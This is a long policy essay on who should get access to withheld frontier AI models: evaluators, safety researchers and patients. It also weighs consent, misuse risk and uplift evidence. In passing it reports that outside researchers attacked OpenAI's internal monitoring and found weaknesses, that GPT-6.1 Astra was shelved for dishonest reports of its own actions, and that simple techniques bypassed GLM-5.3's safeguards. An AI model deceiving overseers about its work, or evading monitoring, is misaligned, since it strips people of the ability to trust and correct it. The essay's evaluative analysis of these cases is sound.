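On 20 October, METR published an external review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It probably did most of this work before Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October. It had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports with less access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with access to documents and staff can therefore weigh evidence that readers of the public report cannot see, even without running new experiments on the model.

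Outsiders have also tested the systems that are supposed to catch misbehaving models. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Nobody could run these tests from outside, because the monitoring covers models used inside the company.

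In its longest investigation at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Results from unreleased models made it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, a position one could defend from public models alone.

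Anthropic let METR state its conclusions freely but redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this study, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic said it removed material that might help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. For a question this important, a second team with the same access would be a useful check.

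Even deep access can be inadequate if investigators have too little time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first gave three outside investigators two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

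### The UK AI Security Institute

A government can shut out another government's evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a state research body, tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, often before release. In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

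A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The official did not accuse the institute of poor security or a leak. The US government understandably wanted to review American models first, since it also approves some of their customers, but the two reviews could have run at the same time. Tests before release are the most likely to change what a company releases. British users then had access to models that their own government's specialists had not been able to test in advance.

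The episode also weakens the idea that a government body is a more secure evaluator than a nonprofit. The institute is publicly funded and does not need developers' money, but it still depended on them and on a foreign government for access to the models.

### Using withheld models to keep up

Some outside safety researchers also want to use withheld models for their own work, as a developer's staff do, to write code, run experiments and check results. They argue that as models take over more research, people with the best model will get more done. If only developers have it, outsiders will fall behind in developing safety methods and may eventually be unable to follow what the developers are doing.

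How much late access holds back outside researchers depends on how fast models improve. Suppose outsiders always get a model three months after the developer's staff. If the speed-up that AI gives researchers doubles every six months, outsiders will work at about 70% of the insiders' pace, which is an inconvenience. If it doubles every month, they will work at one-eighth of that pace, and their work will be nearly irrelevant. METR found that AI has already accelerated work at Anthropic, which makes the concern more urgent, although nobody knows whether the speed-up will keep growing.

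Withholding is only one cause of the gap. Safeguards can block a researcher who builds simulated attacks to test whether monitoring works, because the classifier detects a request for an attack. Some researchers also report that Fable blocks work on how models are trained. Price is another obstacle. At the rates Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview, an experiment with 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would cost $5,000, and researchers usually have to repeat experiments.

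Existing trusted access programs do not fit these researchers well. Glasswing chose organisations whose software many people depend on, so a safety group without such software had little basis for being chosen, even if its security was excellent. Developers could add a route for safety research, as Anthropic has done for biology and cybersecurity.

Parity does not require giving every outsider the same access as an employee, however. A group studying dishonesty in models may need the strongest model but no help with viruses, so a developer can keep the biology safeguards on. The case for parity is also weaker in the first few weeks after a model is ready, when the developer may not yet know whether it is safe to use. For example, giving outsiders GPT-6.1 Astra as a research assistant would have exposed them to the dishonest reports that led OpenAI to shelve it.

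### Leaks, capability research and capture

Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves because they are smaller than developers and may hold secrets from several of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained in either case, but the theft of a key to a withheld model would have been far worse. Working on the developer's premises and hardware reduces this risk.

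Some precautions would damage the evaluators' work. Reuters reported that companies had considered having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Employees are unlikely to speak candidly in front of a company observer. A strict ban on working at two developers would also prevent comparisons like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR uses a less damaging precaution at Anthropic, where even METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

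People may also do capability research and call it safety research. The same experiment can serve both purposes, since a study of why a model fails at long tasks might reveal a danger or show a developer how to make the model better at them. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. Its findings may well make models safer, but OpenAI also gets a better product. A developer judging an application for safety access should therefore ask what the researchers will produce and who will receive it. Research that gives one company a stronger model deserves less priority than a test that anyone can use.

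Capture is harder to prevent, because developers choose their evaluators and an evaluator that offends a developer may not get access again. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive losing free tokens.

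METR's record is some evidence against capture. It reported weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring, and published a finding about accelerating AI research that was likely to increase calls for regulation. But the pressure may lead evaluators to avoid investigating some things, which outsiders can't observe. An organisation with less money and only one host would also find it harder to be blunt. Letting someone other than the developer choose evaluators would give them more freedom, as would fixed terms that the host cannot cut short without publishing a reason.

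Few university groups can match METR's budget for independent evaluation, and deep access takes up the time of both the evaluator and the developer's engineers. If developers offer it only to organisations with large budgets and experienced security staff, a handful of groups will do nearly all the outside scrutiny. A research API would cost money to build, but it could then serve many smaller teams whose questions do not require working inside the company.

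### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers can test public models without an invitation, but testing safeguards often means trying to break the developer's rules, and the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. It also proposes protecting these researchers from account suspension.

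These promises would bind only the companies that made them. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but testing whether a model lies or gives biased answers may not count as security research. A statute could cover both kinds of testing and define good faith the same way for every company. It would need limits, because an attacker who is caught could also claim to have been testing.

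Like right to try, a safe harbour removes a penalty without obliging anyone to supply the product, so it would not give researchers access to a withheld model. But it could make embedded evaluations more informative if it also protected employees who answer an assessor's questions. Thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to say less to Apollo.

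## Patients and other affected people

Unlike biologists, cyber defenders and safety evaluators, patients have no way to get access to withheld systems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a way for patients, parents or carers to apply for a withheld model because of an illness, and Google's Fairwind Program is not meant for them either.

People who sign up through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page can learn only whether their organisation may be eligible. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove that they belong to an organisation, have authority to apply on its behalf, and are doing research that fits its mission. Paying for a subscription does not help them qualify. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI offers its specialist biology model to approved organisations with business contracts and to laboratories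 at US universities.

The developers check applicants' identity, purpose and security, which an institution can prove more easily than someone at home. This excludes patients, probably unintentionally.

Other affected people are in a similar position. A woman who depends on an insulin pump has a strong interest in whether its software is safe, but Anthropic's cyber program is for people who do security work or maintain code. She loses less without access than a patient seeking a treatment does, because the pump's manufacturer can find a flaw and fix it for every user, whereas a child with an ultra-rare disease may have no company working on it.

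### Clinicians, laboratories and foundations

A doctor can sometimes use a restricted model on a patient's behalf. OpenAI's approved uses include clinical work, genomics and therapy development, but the hospital has to be the customer. It must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and normally cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone using its login breaks the terms. A large teaching hospital could accept these duties, but a family doctor could not.

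A vetted laboratory that already studies the disease could take up the patient's question. But OpenAI limits each customer to the work in its approved application, so a laboratory approved to study malaria could not use that approval to design a treatment for a child with a different disease.

A disease foundation can pay a laboratory that has access to a withheld system, or try to qualify for access itself. Foundations often hold patient records that researchers need, and some do their own research. According to Anthropic, the Violet Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies ultra-rare genetic diseases, uses Claude to analyse experiments and draft regulatory filings.

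Anthropic announced rare disease grants on 20 July 2026. One track supported basic research by clinicians, patient organisations and data scientists, and the other supported young biotech companies. Applicants had about two weeks to ask for up to $50,000 in credits, to use over six months.

Grant recipients could spend their credits on Claude Opus or other generally available models that Anthropic had approved for biology, but not on Mythos. Anthropic added that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". The public cannot use a version of Opus with those classifiers loosened, so an exemption would be a modest form of exceptional access. Anthropic did not say how it would decide who got one.

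Several of the call's sample projects concerned treatments made for a single patient, so a parent working with a biotech company could have been a good fit. A parent applying alone would have had a harder time, because Anthropic designed its science program for researchers, though the general rules allow individual adults to apply. The company also assesses each application for biosecurity, and its decision is final.

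### A vaccine for one dog

Paul Conyngham, an AI consultant in Sydney with no background in biology, had a rescue dog called Rosie with mast cell cancer, which usually affects the skin. Rosie had been treated with surgery, chemotherapy and immunotherapy. By June 2025 her vets thought she had one to six months to live, according to UNSW's *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer* (2025).

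Conyngham asked ChatGPT for a plan. He then paid the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to sequence DNA from Rosie and her tumour, which cost $3,000 according to Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026). He used ChatGPT to look for mutations that a vaccine could train her immune system to attack. He then modelled the results with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

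Accounts differ on how much of the analysis Conyngham did himself. In *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Roberts reports that Conyngham picked the targets with AI, and quotes Pall Thordarson, the UNSW chemist who made the vaccine, saying the same. Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) credits the university's sequencing centre with the mutation analysis. Both accounts could be partly right, since Martin Smith, who directs the centre, advised Conyngham throughout.

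Nobody disputes that people did the physical work. Thordarson's team made the vaccine in less than two months, and vets at the University of Queensland injected it. In an essay quoted in Blaze Media's *We need to face the dark health care reality* (2026), Conyngham himself wrote that the chatbots did not collect the samples, sequence the DNA, make the vaccine or administer it.

Finding willing partners and getting permission took more effort than paying for the sequencing. Fortune (2026) reported that the maker of an immunotherapy that looked suitable for Rosie refused to supply it. Conyngham told The Australian that he spent two hours a night for three months on a 100-page ethics application. According to POZ, the founder of a canine cancer charity then heard about him and contacted Rachel Allavena, a Queensland vet who already had ethics approval to test immunotherapy in dogs.

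Rosie had her first injection in December 2025. Several tumours shrank, and within a month she jumped a fence to chase a rabbit. But she was also receiving a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that frees immune cells to attack cancer, and Thordarson says it is hard to tell which treatment did more. One biochemist quoted by Blaze Media thought the checkpoint inhibitor alone was the simplest explanation. Stuff (2026) added that mast cell tumours can behave unpredictably anyway.

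Rosie died before her next vaccine was ready, according to 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026). The article attributes her death to slow manufacturing, but nobody knows whether the first vaccine worked, so it is unclear whether another would have saved her. Conyngham has founded a company, Gamgee, to test personalised vaccines in more dogs. Owners can enter their dogs in its studies through a veterinary oncologist or by applying directly, according to Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund*.

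### A billionaire's cancer

Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, learned in November 2022 that he had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in his spine. It came back in 2024. His oncologist had nothing left to recommend, and he could not get into any trial. He stepped down as chief executive, hired a team and had every test he could get. He writes in *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* that he has had no detectable cancer for more than a year.

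At an event recorded in OpenAI's *From Terminal to Turnaround* (2026), Jacob Stern, who runs Sijbrandij's care and is not a doctor, described how the team used AI. He gave ChatGPT a table of gene activity in the tumour, and it picked out B7-H3, a protein that the team later chose as the target for a cell therapy it is keeping in reserve. He also used ChatGPT to learn enough about vaccine manufacturing to question the scientists who made Sijbrandij's personalised vaccine.

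The team later built agents that could search the literature and analyse data from about 600,000 of Sijbrandij's blood cells. When a change in those cells raised fears of leukaemia, an agent wrote a report in 30 minutes for about $20. Stern did not trust the report on its own, but it prepared him to work with specialists, who investigated further and ruled out the danger.

People found the treatment that seems to have mattered most. Computational biologists noticed that genes typical of fibroblasts, cells that help wounds heal, were unusually active in the tumour. According to The Century of Biology's *Going Founder Mode On Cancer*, a private medical service had meanwhile found an experimental radioactive drug in Germany that targets one of them. Two doses shrank the tumour enough for surgeons to remove most of it. Sijbrandij was taking several other treatments at the time, so he says it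 is impossible to be certain what worked.

A specialist also caught the most frightening mistake. A radiologist reported that the cancer had spread throughout Sijbrandij's lungs, and six of his seven doctors accepted this. The seventh, who had seen about 10,000 sarcoma cases, thought the pattern looked wrong, and it turned out to be left over from COVID-19. Sijbrandij thinks an AI might have suggested that too, which is plausible, but nobody tried using one.

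An engineer quoted by Blaze Media put the cost of all this in the "tens of millions". Connections also helped. Sijbrandij was the largest investor in the company that supplied his first experimental drug, and a close friend ran it. The FDA accepted each of his five expanded access applications within 48 hours, but he struggled with hospital review boards and with getting samples of his own tumour. Another patient could have bought the same $20 report but might have had nobody to act on it.

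Sijbrandij and Conyngham used publicly available AI tools. Their cases suggest that a public model can help a determined amateur talk to experts, but they are not evidence that a withheld model would have done more. This evidence is also selective, since OpenAI is unlikely to invite patients to speak about treatments that failed.

### Reasons to give patients a route

The simplest argument for access is based on rescue. Someone who can save a life with little sacrifice should do it, and serving one more user takes a developer very little computing. Jake Seliger, a writer with terminal throat cancer, made a similar argument about drugs. In the memo *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025), he and his wife complain that the FDA was protecting him from risky treatments when he was already dying of cancer. Surgeons removed his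 tongue in May 2023, and he later got an experimental drug through a trial. He credited the drug with halting his tumours, but he died in 2024.

The duty to rescue is strongest when the help is likely to work. Seliger wanted a drug that had already shrunk or halted other people's tumours, whereas a patient who asks for a model wants something that might suggest a drug. The chance of benefit is much smaller, though for someone with no other options it may still be worth taking. If the model could help someone build a weapon, giving the patient access would also put other people at risk, on top of the expense of computing.

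A second reason is that a public version may take three months to appear. A biologist can pause a project for that long, but a patient with four months to live cannot wait.

The model is seldom the slowest part of developing a treatment. Sijbrandij's personalised vaccine took six months from the first discussion to the injection. Anthropic estimates that getting from a confirmed genetic diagnosis to a treatment takes one to two years, much of it spent waiting for manufacturing slots, running safety studies one after another, and assembling thousands of pages of documents. Public models can already help with the documents. A withheld model would save a patient much time only if it found a treatment that public models would have missed or refused to discuss.

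The argument from fairness is stronger. Persuasion contrasts Sijbrandij, who could hire a team to get him through the system, with Seliger, who could not. Seliger did have connections through his wife, Bess Stillman, who is a doctor. She asked a group of physicians to search the US register of clinical trials for him. Ten of them sent their top five results, and no trial appeared on more than one list. The couple then paid a consultant to narrow the options to five, but two of these had unpublished entry criteria that excluded him.

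A good public model could probably have helped with that search, although no model can find criteria that a company has not published. Access to withheld models through institutions would further advantage people who already have good doctors. If two children have the same mutation, the one at a university hospital might benefit from a restricted model while the one at a small clinic does not, even though helping either would be equally safe. The doctor at the small clinic needs somewhere to send the question, but each family does not need its own login.

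### Reasons to doubt that it would help

Someone still has to turn a model's information into a treatment. The expanded access rules make no exception for drugs that an AI designed. Right to try would not help, because it covers only drugs that have completed a phase 1 trial. These rules reduce the benefit of a withheld model, but they also reduce the danger to the patient, since a doctor, the FDA and an ethics board would normally examine the treatment first. The rules cannot protect someone who tries to make the treatment at home.

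Public models may also be nearly as good as withheld ones, as Opus 5.5 was in protein design once Anthropic had removed its safeguards. Specialist models may have a bigger lead. According to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on several research tasks. But OpenAI has since released newer general models. Safeguards are no longer a serious obstacle for most patients, because Fable now answers many questions about symptoms and lab results. They still make it harder to design a therapy, which few patients could do safely alone.

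The last objection is that access could give people false hope. After a few of Rosie's tumours shrank, Martin Smith asked why nobody was offering the same thing to every human with cancer, and Reason printed his question under its headline. A frightened parent could easily take a confident answer from a secret model as a promise, and the secrecy might make the model seem more powerful than it is. The family could then spend its savings on a badly designed treatment or pass up a useful trial.

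The risk of false hope does little to justify keeping a patient's question from the best model. Desperate people already use public models, and a better one might be more likely to tell them that no treatment can be ready in time. The risk is still a good reason to have an expert read the answer before the patient does.

### An invented request from a parent

In this invented case, a four-year-old girl has a liver disease that doctors have found in only eleven people. One wrong letter in a gene stops her liver from clearing a poison from her blood, and her doctors expect severe brain damage within two years. No company is working on a treatment. Her mother, an accountant, has read about a real case from 2025 in which doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby boy a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. She asks a developer to let her use its withheld model to design a therapy for her daughter.

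The public model has already helped her understand the genetic report, find the other ten patients and write to researchers. But it switches her to a weaker model when she asks how to alter a virus to carry the therapy into the liver without the immune system destroying it. Similar knowledge could help someone make a dangerous virus harder to fight.

**Direct access.** The developer confirms the mother's identity and the girl's diagnosis, then gives her a login. By evening she has a design and a 40-page plan. She will work as hard on the problem as anyone, and she can ask follow-up questions all night. But she cannot tell whether the therapy might also damage a gene that protects against cancer, and she has no laboratory to test it. She emails the plan to six research groups, and five ignore it. Her home laptop now holds advice on evading the immune system, which a thief could find.

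**Access through a clinician.** The girl's geneticist makes the request instead. If the hospital already has approval for this kind of work, the geneticist can start within days. She discards two designs that would be dangerous for a child with a damaged liver and tests a third in cells grown from the girl's skin. If it works, she applies to the FDA, but no company has a file she can rely on, so the hospital must find the manufacturing and safety data itself. The model can draft much of the paperwork. If the hospital has no approval, its lawyers and security staff must apply for it first, so the girl's chances depend partly on where she lives.

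**The developer's staff run the query.** A geneticist at any hospital sends the girl's genetic data and asks which edits could correct her mutation and what to test first. The staff run the model on the developer's own computers. An outside gene therapy specialist checks the designs, and a biosecurity reviewer replaces the instructions for altering a virus with a delivery method that laboratories already use. Two weeks later, the geneticist receives three candidates, the reasons for each, and the tests most likely to rule them out. Anthropic's code scanner similarly gives customers patches without letting them prompt Mythos.

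This last arrangement would make follow-up questions slow, since each answer would need another review, and it would need scarce experts. If each request took 20 hours to review, 1,000 requests a year would occupy about 11 people full-time. The family would have to trust the developer with the girl's genome, so the agreement should forbid the developer from using it for anything else without permission, especially if the developer has its own drug programs, as Anthropic does. The hospital would also want to know who is liable if a reviewed design harms her.

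Even so, having the developer's staff run the query suits this request best at the start. A doctor at any hospital can use this arrangement, and it keeps the most dangerous material inside the company. Once a laboratory is making the therapy and has new questions every day, the geneticist would need her own access.

The reviewers might also conclude that nobody could make and test any of the designs within two years. The mother would then learn this from qualified people after two weeks, while she still had her savings and could look for a trial of another treatment.

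## Consent and risk to other people

When someone misuses or steals an AI system, most of the victims are people who never agreed to the risk and may not know about it. Early access to medicine seldom raises this problem, because a patient who takes an investigational drug bears most of the danger and can weigh it against the disease. The mother who wants a gene therapy for her daughter can accept, as a parent, the risk that a withheld model's design will fail, but she cannot accept for everyone else the risk that a thief will find the model's advice on evading the immune system.

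This difference weakens the case for a right to try AI. The Senate defended the 2018 Act as an "informed assumption of risk", which makes sense only if the person who assumes the risk also bears it. Judge Rogers's argument from necessity has a similar limit. The common law excuses passengers who throw cargo off a ship in danger, but in *United States v. Holmes* (1842) a jury convicted a sailor who had thrown passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. Exposing strangers to a small risk is far less serious than throwing them overboard, but it still needs a justification other than the user's consent.

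### What a user can accept

The user of a withheld model can accept the risk of bad advice, wasted money and some loss of privacy. A biologist might agree to let a developer store her questions for 30 days, or to work with a model whose reports of its own actions are sometimes inaccurate, if the developer warns her first. A consent form could cover these risks much as one covers the risks of a drug.

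Even these risks can affect other people. If a doctor follows bad advice, the patient suffers, so the patient has to consent as well. A person's genome reveals information about their parents and siblings, who may not want a developer to have it.

A user cannot consent on behalf of the people who might be harmed by an engineered virus, an attack on a power grid, or an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. The possible victims number in the millions, and nobody can identify them in advance. A promise to compensate them would not help much either, because few applicants could pay for the damage from even a small disaster.

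Lack of consent alone does not rule out exceptional access, since people routinely impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving or by studying dangerous viruses in city laboratories. Such risks are easier to justify when the people who bear them also benefit. A defender who patches a widely used browser protects many of the same people whom a leak of the model would endanger. When a family seeks a treatment for its child, the family gets nearly all the benefit. But anyone might have a child with a rare disease, so people might agree in advance to let such families request access, if the risk to everyone else were low enough.

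### A test for a single grant

A simple model helps to show how low the risk has to be. Access is worth granting when

b > q × m × L

- *b* is the expected benefit of access, compared with using the best public model.
- *q* is the chance that access would lead to misuse or a leak if the developer applied no controls.
- *m* is the share of that risk that remains after controls such as monitoring and secure logins.
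- *L* is the loss if misuse or a leak happens.

The benefit and the loss must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars or lives. The loss should include only harm that an attacker could not have caused with a model already available. The benefit should include the harm that access prevents, because people who die for lack of a vaccine did not consent to that harm either.

Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even value of q, which is b / (m × L). If the true chance of misuse is higher than this, the developer should refuse. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

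| Request | b | m | L | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory, serious but limited misuse | $1 million | 10% | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same laboratory, misuse could start a pandemic | $1 million | 10% | $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Family with its own login | $10,000 | 50% | $10 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Family's question, run by the developer's staff | $7,000 | 0.1% | $10 billion | About 1 in 1,400 |

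Suppose the true q for the laboratory is 1 in 10,000, and the applicant and controls are the same in both rows. In the first row, the expected loss is $100,000, a tenth of the benefit, so the developer should grant access. In the second row, it is $10 million, ten times the benefit, so the developer should refuse.

The family's expected benefit is $10,000, based on a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a life valued at $10 million. Having staff run the query costs $3,000 in experts' time but leaves far less risk, so the request can be approved at a chance of misuse more than 300 times higher than a direct login would allow. It is often easier for a developer to cut the remaining risk by a factor of ten than to find an applicant with ten times as much to gain.

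One objection to the model is that a large enough benefit to one person can outweigh any harm to others. Someone who finds this unfair could give strangers' losses extra weight. Counting each dollar of those losses as ten would make every break-even q in the table ten times stricter. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify endangering strangers would reject the inequality altogether, but would also have to oppose a lot of ordinary research on viruses.

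### Risk over many grants

A developer that approves one laboratory will probably approve others. In the first row, where q is 1 in 10,000, the risk after controls is 1 in 100,000 per grant. If the grants are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n grants is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 1,000 grants, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000.

The expected benefit grows too. After 10,000 grants it would be $10 billion, against an expected loss of $1 billion, so each grant still passes the test. But a developer might reasonably refuse to accept a 10% risk of a $10 billion disaster. Later grants are also likely to do less good, because a sensible developer would first admit the applicants with the most to gain.

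Grants share risks because many users depend on the same login system, classifiers and vendors. One flaw could let an attacker into hundreds of accounts at once. A developer therefore has to consider the program's total risk as well as the risk of each application for access.

### How little anyone knows about q and L

A program with no known misuse may still be too risky. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n attempts, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. After 300 grants without known misuse, the rate could still be 1 in 100. These grants would have had controls, so they would measure only the product q × m. Showing that this product is below 1 in 10,000, as the vaccine laboratory in the first row requires, would take about 30,000 such grants. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June, and outsiders had gained access to its model on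 the day Anthropic announced it.

A phase 3 drug trial with 3,000 patients can also miss a side effect that harms 1 in 1,000. But a side effect harms the person who took the drug, and doctors are monitoring that person. Misuse of a model could harm someone on another continent a year later, with nothing to link the harm to the grant of access.

Estimates of L vary even more. Several biosecurity specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995. At the other extreme, the World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company worries about biology partly because a virus can spread far beyond its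 first target. It also acknowledges that the company's staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

#### What trials of novices have found

Researchers have tried to measure *uplift*, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than with the internet alone. In a trial by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans of those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, and found fewer critical failures in them. But making a weapon is much harder than writing a plan to acquire one. An earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic found no uplift, though it had only eight participants and used fairly basic tasks.

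*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

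So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models' mistakes may explain much of this result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND of the participants' transcripts. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models and even weaker evidence about withheld ones.

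AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that users were not making full use of them.

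How worrying this is depends partly on how hard laboratory work is to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial gives this some support, since about 1 novice in 17 finished the core tasks with no human guidance, but the rest did not, despite having eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

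A developer could not calculate q from even a precise estimate of uplift alone. If an attacker had a 1% chance of success using only the internet, an uplift of 1.4 times would raise it to 1.4%, but nobody knows whether 1% is the right starting point or how many people would try. Most of this research concerns novices, whereas a trusted access program mainly admits trained scientists. They need less help with laboratory technique, so the danger is that a stronger model gives them ideas they would not have had, or that someone steals their access.

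Specialists disagree about the present danger. According to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built specifically for biology improve. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told *The Irish Times* that he expected a breakthrough in AI and biology like the one Mythos brought in hacking, and potentially a major bioweapon incident within a year. A developer might accept the vaccine laboratory's request if it believed Endy but refuse it if it believed Hausenloy.

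### How the capability gap shrinks the benefit

The benefit of access falls as the alternatives improve. These include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka calculated these figures by finding the first public closed model to match each open model's score on a general index of ability.

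Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

In hacking, the lag may be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure in October does not mean the lag had grown again.

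Raschka's estimate starts from the date a closed model became public, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For someone who wants a withheld model, the gap can therefore be longer than the published figures. None of these estimates measures virology or drug design specifically.

Open-weight models have already caught up with Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview in one important respect, the ability to build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is also strong at this. Anthropic's researchers published the paper about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has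 a commercial interest in making a rival look dangerous, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

When another model catches up with the withheld one, the effect on the case for access depends on the new model's safeguards. If it is a public model with strong safeguards, ordinary users no longer need the withheld model, but attackers still cannot get the same help. Making an exception then has less benefit while the possible loss stays high, so the developer should become less willing to make one. If it is an open-weight model with weak safeguards, the extra benefit and the extra loss both fall, because a virologist whom Fable blocks could use the new model, and so could an attacker.

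Slow decisions waste much of the benefit of access. Suppose a withheld model is worth $100,000 a month to a laboratory at first, and this value falls steadily to zero over four months. Access from the first day is worth $200,000, but access after a two-month review is worth only $50,000, a loss of three-quarters. Delay also uses up cyber defenders' head start, which AISI describes as preparation time.

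### Pig organs and infection

Some medical treatments could endanger people other than the patient. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into David Bennett, who was 57 and too ill for a human one. The FDA had allowed the operation under expanded access. Bennett died two months later, and doctors found a pig virus in the heart that tests on the donor animal had missed. There is no evidence that the virus spread to anyone else, but the case showed that careful screening can fail the first time a treatment is tried.

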